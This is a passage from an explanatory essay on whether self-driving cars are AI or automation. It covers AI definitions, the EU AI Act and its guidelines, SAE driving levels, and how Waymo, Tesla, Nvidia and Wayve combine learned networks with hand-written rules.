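Critics object that definitions like these are too broad. The simplest agents in Russell and Norvig's textbook follow rules such as braking when the car in front brakes, so a program that follows only the two-second braking rule would qualify as an agent. McCarthy even argued that a thermostat can have beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. The philosopher John Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise must be false.

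Russell and Norvig accept that someone could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 when given 2 + 2, but they think this would not help anyone understand a calculator. They think AI deals with machines that have substantial computing power and face difficult decisions. These are matters of degree, so AI has no exact starting point. This matters little for a robotaxi, which has to make difficult decisions throughout every trip, but it does mean that the label conveys very little. Knowing only that a car is AI in this sense does not tell a person how it works or whether anyone understands it.

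### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck observed in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play draughts well, critics said that it wasn't really thinking. She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's practical successes, which leaves AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Rodney Brooks, who then ran MIT's AI laboratory, complained to *Wired* in 2002 that once researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people call it just a computation. This tendency is known as the AI effect. A popular saying, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

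The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and critics said this was brute force and showed no real understanding of chess.

The critics may have been fair. Before 1997, many people assumed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat a world chess champion, because people who play chess well can usually do many other difficult things. Deep Blue won but could do nothing else, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess requires less general intelligence than people had thought. Someone who watched a robotaxi cross a city could reasonably conclude the same about driving.

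Some people conclude instead that a system stops being AI once somebody understands it. This would make the claim that developers do not understand AI true by definition, so the claim would provide no information about GPT-4o or a Waymo car. The small network that adds numbers by rotating around a circle, like a clock hand, would have stopped being AI in 2023, when Nanda and colleagues explained it, although none of its parameters had changed. If interpretability researchers fully succeeded, no system would count as AI anymore, even if the systems themselves stayed the same.

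The argument about cars can become circular in the same way. Someone might call a self-driving car automation because its engineers understand it, then argue that the engineers must understand it because it is automation. To avoid this, that person would have to look at what the car's software does and what its engineers can explain.

### What cars share with chatbots

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, became senior safety adviser to the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, in 2021. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she writes that the AI in cars works on the same principles as ChatGPT. Just as a language model predicts the next word, a car's software uses what it learned from labelled images to estimate what is on the road and how to get round it.

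Cummings argues that chatbots and self-driving cars fail in similar ways. A chatbot may answer a question differently if the user reorders the words, and a car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. Some cars also brake hard for no obvious reason, which engineers call phantom braking. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about this from owners of two Tesla models, and Cummings wrote that the cause was still a mystery.

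The taxi example shows one way phantom braking could happen. If a trained network gives a shadow a 1% chance of being a pedestrian, the taxi will brake, and its calculation of whether to brake will be correct. The engineers could know every step of that calculation without knowing why the network gave the shadow that 1% chance.

Cummings also describes two crashes involving Cruise robotaxis. In June 2022 one began a left turn across traffic and then stopped in the middle of the junction. It had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The oncoming car hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both vehicles. In March 2023 another Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, a faulty model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The model also rejected readings from the car's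 laser sensor, which had located the bus correctly.

These cases resemble the network that could estimate the matter in a simulated universe only when the galaxies came from the simulation program it had trained on. Each system applied what had worked on familiar cases to an unfamiliar one. But a hand-written model of a bus could make the same mistake if its programmer had not accounted for articulated buses. IEEE Spectrum also lists crashes that Cummings blames on faulty software, and she argues that self-driving technology moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Such errors could just as well be in hand-written code, so the crashes don't show how much of a car's behaviour comes from training.

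One of her broader claims, that language models could not cope with missing information, now looks wrong. By late 2026, the best of them were working out the rules of games that came with no instructions. Her main comparison does not depend on this claim. If a car relies on trained networks to recognise its surroundings, its engineers face at least some of the same difficulties as chatbot developers, whether or not they call the car AI.

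### The European Union's definition

In law, the definition of AI decides who has to follow certain rules. Most of the obligations in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concern "AI systems", a term that Article 3(1) defines in a single long sentence. A separate set covers general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that sentence into seven parts:

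- The system runs on machines.
- It works with some independence from people.
- It may adapt after release.
- It has objectives, which may be explicit or implicit.
- It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
- Its outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- Those outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The two-second braking rule meets nearly all of these conditions. It runs on a computer, acts without waiting for the driver, has the objective of avoiding a collision, and produces a decision that slows the car. The word "may" means a system does not have to adapt after release, so it does not matter that the rule never changes. For the same reason, a trained network can qualify even if its parameters stay fixed while the car is on the road.

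Only the fifth condition, the ability to infer, could exclude the braking rule, and the Commission calls that ability "indispensable". It explains that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the building phase, when the system derives how it will work through AI techniques. In the braking exercise, gradient descent derived the neuron's threshold from labelled examples. An engineer chose the threshold for the hand-written rule, so the machine inferred nothing.

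However, the law does not limit inference to training. According to Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the start of the European Parliament and Council's text, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But the recital also includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among AI techniques. These approaches draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. MYCIN's developers wrote all its rules, so the first statement seems to exclude it and the second to include it.

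One way to make sense of this is to distinguish carrying out a rule from combining rules to reach a new conclusion. The two-second rule only compares a number with a threshold, while MYCIN chains many rules and arrives at results, such as 0.82, that its developers never wrote down. If the Commission had applied this distinction consistently, the law would at least be clear.

### Applying the definition

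The Commission's guidelines give many examples, including these:

| System | AI under the guidelines? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | It learns patterns from the examples |
| Early expert systems for medical diagnosis | Yes | They draw conclusions from experts' encoded knowledge |
| The AI in self-driving cars | Yes | It predicts and decides in an extremely complex environment |
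| Chess program that uses minimax and a scoring formula | No | It applies predefined rules without learning from data |
| Ordinary spreadsheet | No | It follows fixed instructions |
| Forecast that always predicts the past average price | No | A basic statistical rule is enough to match its performance |
| Machine learning that speeds up part of a weather simulation | No | It only makes an established method more efficient |

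Minimax is the look-ahead method used by the chess program described earlier. Deep Blue, the most famous AI system of the 1990s, worked in roughly the same way, so it would apparently not count as AI under European law.

This is hard to reconcile with the treatment of expert systems. Like MYCIN, a chess program that finds a checkmate six moves ahead has reached a conclusion that nobody wrote into it. The European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the approaches that count as AI, and minimax is a search method. It includes sorting among the operations such systems can use to reason, but excludes database software that sorts records. It presents early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, then sixteen paragraphs later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

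Data Protection Report, a blog by lawyers, finds no obvious logic behind the examples. Its best guess is that the definition covers systems with complex rules but not those with basic rules, whether or not people wrote the rules. This guess fits the spreadsheet and the expert system, but not Deep Blue.

The most disputed example is logistic regression, the method behind both the braking neuron and the spam filter described earlier. The Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate long-established ways of doing it, and it names linear and logistic regression as examples. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, took this to mean that all systems based on logistic regression are outside the definition. On that reading, one paragraph of the guidelines classifies a spam filter trained on labelled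 emails as AI, while another excludes it if it uses logistic regression, the most common simple method.

The answer matters because banks and insurers use regression to decide who gets a loan or a policy, and at what price. Data Protection Report notes that an exclusion would free many of these systems from the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Companies can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking those requirements, and up to 7% for using AI in a prohibited way.

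The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, argues for a much narrower exclusion. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that the paragraph is about systems that improve optimisation. The guidelines distinguish this from adjusting a model that makes decisions. A regression model that helps decide who qualifies for public benefits would therefore still be AI. This reading is more convincing, because recital 12 expressly includes machine learning that learns from data, and guidelines cannot overrule the law they explain.

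ICCL also objects to two of the Commission's reasons for excluding systems from the definition. The first is that a method's use over many years may indicate that it is only "basic data processing". The second is that a basic statistical rule could match the performance of some machine-learning systems. The first looks like the AI effect written into official guidance, since a technique becomes less likely to count as AI as people get used to it. Data Protection Report suggests a sensible motive for it. The Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks nobody yet understands well, and people have had decades to learn how regression goes wrong.

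Even so, the guidelines do not classify systems by whether people understand them, so a system's status as AI in European law does not show whether its developers can explain it. The guidelines count MYCIN's type of program as AI, although a doctor can read its rules. They exclude machine learning that imitates clouds or turbulence inside a weather simulation, although this could be a neural network that nobody can read.

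### Later changes, and what the law means for cars

The Commission first released the guidelines in February 2025. The European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) describes them as non-binding guidelines that the Commission will update as new questions come up. ICCL criticized two of their reasons the next day, but the version the Commission adopted that July still contains both. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

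In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the new text, shows no change to the definition in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which include the new deadlines, still count systems built on experts' encoded rules as AI, so the contradiction remains.

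In paragraph 55 of its guidelines, the European Commission writes that self-driving cars use AI systems to make predictions in real time, among many kinds of road user and in "a practically infinite number of possible situations". It says that non-AI systems, which are typically based on historical data, scientific data or predefined rules, cannot deal with so much complexity.

The paragraph refers to AI systems "deployed in" cars, so other software in the same car may not be AI. The Commission also offers no evidence about any particular company's car. But a car contains an AI system under the Act if even one trained network helps it drive, so the dispute over expert systems and chess programs doesn't affect cars with such a network. The dispute would matter for a car that ran entirely on hand-written rules, and the guidelines give no clear answer for that case.

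Calling a car AI also has limited legal effect in the EU. The European Commission names autonomous vehicles as a possible example of high-risk AI, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act has only limited direct application to motor vehicles, as with aircraft and trains. The EU sets the requirements for AI in these products through their own safety laws.

The EU took its definition almost word for word from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that had revised its own in 2023. The main difference in wording is that the OECD puts independence and adaptation in a separate sentence, which states only that AI systems vary in both. The OECD also names the subjects that "AI" typically covers, including computer vision, robotics and knowledge-based approaches, so a car that recognises pedestrians fits easily. Its definition does not exclude rules that people wrote,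 so a lawyer who wanted to keep the two-second rule out of it would have to rely entirely on the word "infers".

### Why engineers say "automated driving system"

Anyone who thinks that self-driving cars are only automation could point to the car industry's own vocabulary. The most widely used standard on the subject is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, a professional association of engineers. It avoids "self-driving car" and uses "automated driving system" for the hardware and software that can together do all the driving on a sustained basis.

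The word "automated" in this term refers to who does the driving. SAE's first stated purpose is to clarify the role of the human driver, if there is one, and SAE divides systems into levels according to that role. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise it. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, it can bring the car to safety without help, though it may work only in certain places or conditions. At Level 5, it can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could.

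None of these definitions covers how the software works. A manufacturer could put the same trained network into two cars and design one for a driver who supervises and the other for passengers who sleep. The first would be Level 2 and the second Level 4. SAE International states that a higher level does not imply more sophisticated technology. An automated driving system could run on a single neural network or on hand-written rules.

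Under SAE's standard, a Waymo robotaxi counts as "driving automation", but automatic emergency braking does not, because the braking system intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. The standard therefore excludes the two-second rule, which might surprise people who think of automation as a set of simple rules.

The reasons for avoiding other words also have nothing to do with hand-written rules. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that state laws, the industry and the public all use "autonomous" differently, and that people apply "self-driving" to systems with very different abilities. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an SAE magazine, adds that "autonomous" suggests a car that governs itself. According to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, the word also poorly describes vehicles that depend on communication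 and cooperation with the outside world. SAE also objects to "automated vehicle" because people automate driving, not the vehicle, and many cars can drive themselves one moment and be driven by a person the next.

### When people do the work

Calling a product "not real AI" is sometimes an accusation of fraud, meaning that people secretly do what the company says its software does. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate promised that customers could buy from any online shop with one tap, because its AI would fill in the order forms. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors.

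According to the indictment, he told investors that the app completed more than 90% of purchases automatically, when the true figure was effectively zero. Hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre filled in the forms by hand. Prosecutors allege that he hid this from most of his employees by restricting access to the figures. The company ran out of money in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything.

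Judging this accusation does not require a definition of intelligence. If a worker typed in the customer's address, the software did not do that task, regardless of whether it would have used a trained network or a list of rules. This is the easiest sense of "not real AI" to prove or disprove, because payroll records and computer logs can show what happened.

Robotaxi companies also employ people who help the cars remotely. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's staff could not keep up with the cars' requests. But software that needs occasional help is very different from Nate's. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then the head of Cruise, wrote that its cars were getting remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average. That help probably came at some of the hardest moments, so the percentage understates how much the cars depended on it, but the software drove without help the rest of the time.

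## Which parts of a self-driving car are written by hand and which are learned

As far as outsiders can tell, trained networks now do most of the driving in a robotaxi. For the cars that won the driverless races of 2005 and 2007, programmers wrote the rules for nearly all driving decisions by hand. Since then, networks have taken over recognising objects, predicting how they will move and, most recently, choosing the car's path. At least one leading company, Waymo, still checks the chosen path against fixed limits.

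### The jobs in driving

In *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of slides from Waymo, Vanhoucke divides driving into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The car then has to convert the chosen path into movements of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

A modular system gives these jobs to separate parts, which pass information along in an agreed format. The part that detects objects might send the planner a message that a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead, walking left at 1 metre per second. If the car then drives at the pedestrian, engineers can check this message. If it was correct, the fault lies in the planner or a later part. But the format also limits the information the planner receives. If it has no field for whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone, the planner can't take that into account.

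Each part of a modular self-driving system can be a set of hand-written rules, a trained network or a mixture of the two, and the balance between them has changed a great deal in twenty years.

### Two race winners

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised both races. Stanley, the Volkswagen that won the 2005 desert race, had about 30 software modules. Lasers on its roof measured the height of the ground ahead (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006, *Stanley*). In its simplest form, a hand-written test marked a spot as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres.

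That test wrongly marked 12.6% of the drivable ground in the team's data as an obstacle, because small errors in the car's estimated tilt could make flat road look like a wall. The lasers pointed at ground up to 30 metres away, where an error of half a degree moves a point by about 26 centimetres.

The team rewrote the test by hand to allow for errors in the tilt, then had a computer tune its numbers, including its thresholds, from driving data. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the program treated the strip under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. The program changed one number at a time, kept any change that improved the labels, and tried smaller changes when nothing helped. The error rate fell to 0.002%.

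Stanley also learned during the race. Its lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, too short a distance for the speeds the team wanted. The software therefore noted the colour of ground that the lasers had just found safe and looked for similar colours further away, often as far as 70 metres. When the car moved from pavement to grass, this colour model adapted in less than a second. But the team did not trust it to steer. If the camera found no clear path within 40 metres, a hand-written rule slowed the car to 25 miles per hour.

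People wrote the planner too. It compared possible paths ten times a second, using a formula that penalised hitting obstacles, leaving the course and straying from the middle of the road. Stanley did not have to predict traffic, because the organisers paused any vehicle that another was about to overtake.

The 2007 race took place among other cars on the streets of an abandoned army base. Boss, a Chevrolet from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, won. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports that Boss's tracking software represented each moving object as a box or a point and did not classify vehicles. Boss predicted where a vehicle on a road would go by assuming that it would follow its lane, and considered several possibilities wherever the driver had a choice.

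Its rules for junctions were very detailed. The first vehicle to reach a zone that began about 3 metres before its stop line had the right to go first. To settle near-ties, the software treated vehicles on the right as having arrived slightly early and those on the left as slightly late. If Boss had to cross moving traffic, it calculated the gap it needed:

required gap = time to cross + delay in the system + safety spacing

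Suppose these are 5, 0.5 and 2 seconds, or 7.5 seconds in total. A car 90 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second will arrive in 6 seconds, so Boss waits. If the car is 150 metres away, it will arrive in 10 seconds, and Boss can go once the gap has stayed long enough for a full second. This is close to the time-to-collision rule, and an engineer could explain each wait in the same way. But Boss's software did not distinguish one kind of moving object from another, so it could not have followed a police officer's hand signals.

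Trained networks took over object recognition first of these jobs, as image recognition improved in the years after the races. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's early cars used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green. Prediction came next. Vanhoucke describes MotionLM, a Waymo system from 2023 that turns movements into a vocabulary and predicts the next "word" for several road users at once, much as a language model does with text. Planning changed last. Exact dates are hard to give because companies rarely announce when a network replaces rules in the cars that customers use.

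### Nvidia's car: a picture in, steering out

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the experimental Nvidia car that Knight wrote about the following year. Nvidia's engineers tried to replace the separate parts with a single network, which received the picture from one forward-facing camera and produced a steering command. They neither wrote code to find lanes nor labelled lanes in the pictures.

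In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon had already built a system that steered using a network with 30 hidden neurons. A later DARPA project trained a network to drive a model car, which averaged about 20 metres between crashes in difficult surroundings. The car also tended to drive towards the sun when it was low.

To collect training data, Nvidia recorded the view from three cameras while a person drove. By 28 March 2016 it had about 72 hours of driving. The team kept only the parts where the driver was staying in a lane and took ten pictures from each second of video. The label for each picture was 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn in metres. A bend with a radius of 50 metres has a label of 0.02, and a straight road has a label of 0. (The radius of a straight road is infinite, which would be useless as a label.) The loss was the average of:

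(network's command − correct command)²

If the network gave 0.015 on the 50-metre bend, its squared error would be 0.000025, and back-propagation would adjust the weights to reduce it.

Good drivers rarely drift towards a ditch, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The engineers used pictures from the side cameras, distorting some of them, to show how the road would look from a car that was out of position. They labelled these pictures with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

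The network had nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had about 27 million connections, because most of its layers reuse a small set of weights at many positions in the picture. Developers set the first layer by hand to put the pictures on a standard scale, and training set the weights in the other eight.

On a typical drive from Nvidia's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. In its simulations, the team assumed that a person would need six seconds to take over, correct the car and hand back control. If that was also true on the road, a person intervened about once every five minutes. The 98% excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, which a person handled. The car also drove 10 miles on a motorway with no interventions.

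In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) write that the car's own adaptive cruise control, rather than the network, controlled its speed. The most famous example of a car whose engineers could not explain its actions therefore combined a learned steering system with an ordinary driver-assistance feature.

The same paper describes two repairs to such a system. An early version, on a small robot, kept wandering off a path after a few tens of metres. The engineers suspected that it had learned to recover when it was too far to one side but not when it was pointing the wrong way. They added rotated pictures to the training data, and the robot stayed on the path. In Las Vegas, they trained the car on a demonstration course during a rainy spell. It drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane after workers changed the fences and banners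 around the track. The team recorded the new conditions and retrained the network. In both cases, the engineers guessed what was missing from the data, added it and tested the result, rather than looking for a faulty instruction.

### What the steering network looked at

Nvidia's engineers tried to find out what the network was using. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) made a map of each layer that processes the picture by averaging the layer's activity at every position. They enlarged the last layer's map to the size of the one before it, multiplied the two together and repeated this back to the original picture. The result highlighted the areas with the most activity through all these layers.

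The method sensibly highlighted lane markings, the lower parts of parked cars and the grass at the edge of an unmarked road. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed that the training data contained nothing like it. It did not highlight a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing, which is of little use for deciding where to steer.

The highlighted areas could look plausible even if the network did not rely on them, so the researchers tested the network on 200 images. Moving only the highlighted areas (and a margin around them) sideways changed the steering nearly as much as moving the whole image, while moving only the background changed it much less.

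This is good evidence of where the network got its information, but it does not show how a row of parked cars led to a particular steering angle, or what the network would do on a road with misleading markings. In 2020, when a newer version could steer for about 500 kilometres on motorways between takeovers, Nvidia's engineers wrote that it is usually impossible to understand fully how a large network produces its output. They described such networks as "extremely complex rules-based systems in which the rules are learned". If that description is right, saying that a car follows rules does not imply that anyone wrote them or can read them.

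### How separate parts can learn together

People often use "end-to-end" to mean a single network like Nvidia's. Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of research, uses it to describe a way of training. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end."

Suppose one part of a system judges how much room there is ahead and another chooses a speed:

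room = *a* × camera reading

speed = *b* × room

The camera reading is 2, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. The first part gives 2 for the room, and the second gives a speed of 1 metre per second. A careful driver in the same place chose 2 metres per second. With the squared error as the loss, the slopes are:

slope for *b* = 2 × (1 − 2) × room = −4

slope for *a* = 2 × (1 − 2) × *b* × camera reading = −2

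With a learning rate of 0.05, *b* rises to 0.7 and *a* to 1.1. The speed becomes 0.7 × 1.1 × 2, or 1.54, which is closer to the driver's choice. Both parts have improved, although nobody supplied the correct amount of room for training the first part.

A hand-written format between the parts can prevent this. If the first part could output only "room" or "no room", a slight change in *a* would usually leave the output unchanged. The slope would then be zero, so training could not use it to improve the first part.

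With end-to-end training, the number that passes between the parts may not mean what its name suggests. If *a* doubles and *b* halves, the speed is the same but the "room" is twice as large. An engineer who wants to interpret such numbers has to train the parts separately, so that each number has a known meaning, or add an output that people can read.

### An officer at a crash

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published late in 2025, describes large components that pass each other both embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers, and readable information such as objects and road layout. The training signal can travel back through the whole system.

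Suppose two cars have collided at a junction. A police officer in the road is holding back the cross traffic and waving a Waymo car past the wreck and through a red light.

**Sensing.** Cameras record the officer's uniform and gestures, lidar measures distances with laser light, and radar measures speeds. The car also has a detailed map of the junction. People chose the sensors and decided to give the car a map, though Waymo uses AI to keep the map up to date.

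**The sensor fusion encoder.** This network combines the sensors' readings and locates the officer, the wreck and any traffic cones. In older systems, a programmer decided what to record about each object. Waymo's engineers still require the encoder to output objects, but training largely determines how it describes them. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that driving involves "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". Waymo gave the reporter few details, but he suspects the method resembles one the company published in 2024. In that method, the numbers describing a pedestrian might include the position of the arms, which would be useful here.

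The **vision-language model** is a language model that also accepts images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then on driving data, so it can draw on general knowledge of what police officers and crashes are. It learned to interpret such scenes from examples, not from a written list of gestures. Vanhoucke's slides show a model of this kind responding to an overturned car on tram tracks with advice to slow down, watch the emergency workers and perhaps take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that these models are too slow to control a car from moment to moment and have a poor sense of space. The model therefore provides hints to the rest of the system, while the encoder handles anything that needs a fast reaction.

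The **world decoder** uses information from the other two networks to predict what everyone will do and to propose a path for the car. It might predict that the cross traffic will stay where it is and propose a slow path around the wreck. Training sets its parameters, partly with recorded driving and partly with reinforcement learning in simulation. People still choose what to reward, such as safety, comfort and obedience to traffic law.

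**The validation layer.** A separate system checks the proposed path and can reject it before the car carries it out.

Waymo first trains large "teacher" networks, then uses them to train the smaller "student" networks that run in the car. This method, called distillation, produces students that reproduce the teachers' behaviour fast enough for use on the road.

The table compares Waymo's design with the two race winners.

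| Job | Stanley (2005) | Boss (2007) | Waymo's published design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding obstacles and objects | Written tests with tuned thresholds; learned road colours | Mostly written tests | Learned |
| Predicting traffic | Not needed | Written assumptions about lanes | Learned |
| Choosing a path | Written formula | Written rules and formulas | Learned |
| Checking the chosen path | Part of the planner | Part of the planner | Separate AI-based layer with fixed limits |
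| Turning the path into steering and braking | Written | Written | Not described |

### Fixed limits in an AI-based check

Waymo calls the validation layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo also writes that the layer checks every path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". Both descriptions can be true, because a fixed limit can depend on a learned judgement.

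Take a limit on stopping distance, which for a car moving at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *d* is:

stopping distance = *v*² / (2 × *d*)

At 5 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 2.5 metres. A programmer can write a rule that rejects any path on which the car could not stop before reaching a person. Everyone can understand the formula. But if a network supplies the person's position and misses the officer altogether, the rule will approve a path straight through the officer. (This is an illustration, since Waymo has not published its limits.)

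If the validation layer had a simple rule against crossing a red light, it would reject the correct path in this scene, because an officer's signals override the light. The layer must allow for that exception, and a programmer could not list every gesture an officer might use. This may be one reason Waymo uses AI in the layer, but the company has not explained how the layer decides when an exception applies.

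Waymo's layer therefore differs from Pan and colleagues' emergency-braking monitor, which follows hand-written rules. The layer's fixed limits may be as easy to understand as those rules, but its learned components may not be.

### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla once wrote much more of its driving software by hand. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said at a conference in 2025 that the company had used a modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a programmer would have to decide how far a car may cross the centre line to avoid a deep puddle, and how that distance changes if a cyclist is coming the other way.

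With version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced this code with a network trained on millions of video clips. HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026* repeats the usual figure of more than 300,000 lines of code removed. That figure comes from Tesla's release notes, which applied it to driving on city streets, so it does not show how many hand-written rules remained elsewhere in the software.

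Tesla's system also does more than turn camera images into steering. According to HackerNoon, Elluswamy listed several outputs that people can read, including a three-dimensional map of occupied space, objects, traffic signals, road boundaries and decisions expressed in plain language. These could help an engineer find out whether the network had detected the officer at the crash. They would not prove that the network chose its path for the reason stated in its output. Claude's description of carrying the 1, for example, did not match how it had added 36 and 59.

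Wayve has argued for a single large network since 2017. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this with the older practice of dividing driving into components and engineering them largely by hand. Yet Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could find no details of how it works, though Wayve wrote in 2024 about an emergency reflex that could use extra sensors. Understanding AI suggests this may be a little like Waymo's sensor fusion encoder.

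Nearly everything known about the inside of these systems comes from the companies. Outsiders can watch how the cars drive, but that is weak evidence about how they work. HackerNoon describes a Tesla owner who crossed the United States in early 2026, driving 2,732 miles without touching the wheel or pedals. If the account is accurate, the system drove well on that trip, but a separate rule may still have overruled the network at times.

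### Why people thought Waymo ran on rules

In 2009, before deep learning had transformed image recognition, Google began the project that became Waymo. Some of the engineers who led it had worked on the DARPA race cars. It was therefore reasonable to assume that Waymo's cars worked much like the race cars. In 2022 Chollet attributed driverless cars to millions of lines of code written by people. In *AI makes self-driving cars possible*, an August 2024 newsletter for Fortune, Lazzaro described Waymo's cars as combining very detailed maps, rule-based systems and machine learning.

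Waymo had done little to correct this impression. Lazzaro noticed that its website never mentioned AI and referred to machine learning only briefly. Eran Ofir, who runs a driving-software company, told her that the reason was regulation, because carmakers did not want the arguments about chatbots to affect their permits.

The company changed its approach that October. Waymo wrote in *Behind the Innovation* that it used AI and machine learning throughout its system, and described the Waymo Foundation Model, which combines driving data with the general knowledge of language models. In the same month, its researchers published EMMA, a version of Gemini that turns camera images directly into paths, objects and road layouts. They wrote that EMMA, a research prototype, needed too much computing power and was poor at judging space.

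Waymo gave a fuller account at the end of 2025, when it published the design that this section has followed. Understanding AI compared the design with the company's research papers, interviewed Dolgov, and concluded that the popular view of Waymo's system as a clumsy collection of hand-written rules was wrong or at least greatly exaggerated.

This does not prove that Lazzaro was wrong in August 2024, because a later design does not show exactly what was in the cars then. Her description also mentioned machine learning, and Waymo still uses maps and fixed limits. But calling Waymo's cars rule-based would now be misleading without adding that networks do the recognising, predicting and planning.

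### Waymo's complaint about black boxes

In August 2026 Waymo published its ten lessons, including the warning "You can't build trust with a black box". It argued that when a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, people find it hard to understand how the system makes decisions. Waymo called its separate validation layer "non-negotiable" for running driverless cars on a large scale.

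Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the software in Waymo's cars, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car cannot refresh the page and try again. He said Waymo had tried "pure end-to-end systems" and found that they "are not able to meet our safety bar". Waymo also described gradually turning a driver-assistance system into a driverless one as a "false summit". It named no competitor, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took this as an attack on Tesla.

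Waymo's rivals had already given most of their answer. Wayve and Tesla expect simple, large networks to work best in the end, as they have in other areas of AI. Wayve also says its network can adapt to new cities and vehicles within weeks, according to Sequoia Capital's interview with Kendall, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Nvidia's engineers argued in 2016 that separate parts do well on the targets people choose for them, such as finding lane markings, but that these may not be the best targets for driving. By 2020 they were also saying that high performance inevitably means losing some ability to explain the details.

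Some of this criticism targets a design that Waymo no longer uses. The case against hand-coded modules was strong, but Waymo's modules are large networks that can learn together, and Waymo itself now criticizes the "modular spaghetti" of the industry's early days. Nvidia's position in 2020 was also close to Waymo's, since its engineers recommended combining their network with other sensors, maps and independent systems.

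Waymo's argument is more convincing about testing than about understanding. Its engineers know what each component is for, so they can compare the encoder's list of objects with what was on the road. If the officer is missing from the list, they know where to start looking for the fault. This is an advantage over a network with no readable outputs. But the planner also receives embeddings that nobody can fully read, so a correct list does not explain why the planner chose one path over another. The validation layer can block a dangerous path, but it does not explain the planner's choice either.

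Each side also has money at stake. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the most driverless experience. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), and its appeal to investors depends on having a different and better method. Understanding AI suspects that the differences are smaller than either side admits.

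### What the companies have not published

Waymo reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which is much better evidence than any diagram that its whole system works. This mileage does not show how much the validation layer contributes. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often the layer rejects a path, how often those rejections are correct, and what the car does next. Waymo's descriptions of its design do not include this information, list the fixed limits, or identify which checks use trained networks.

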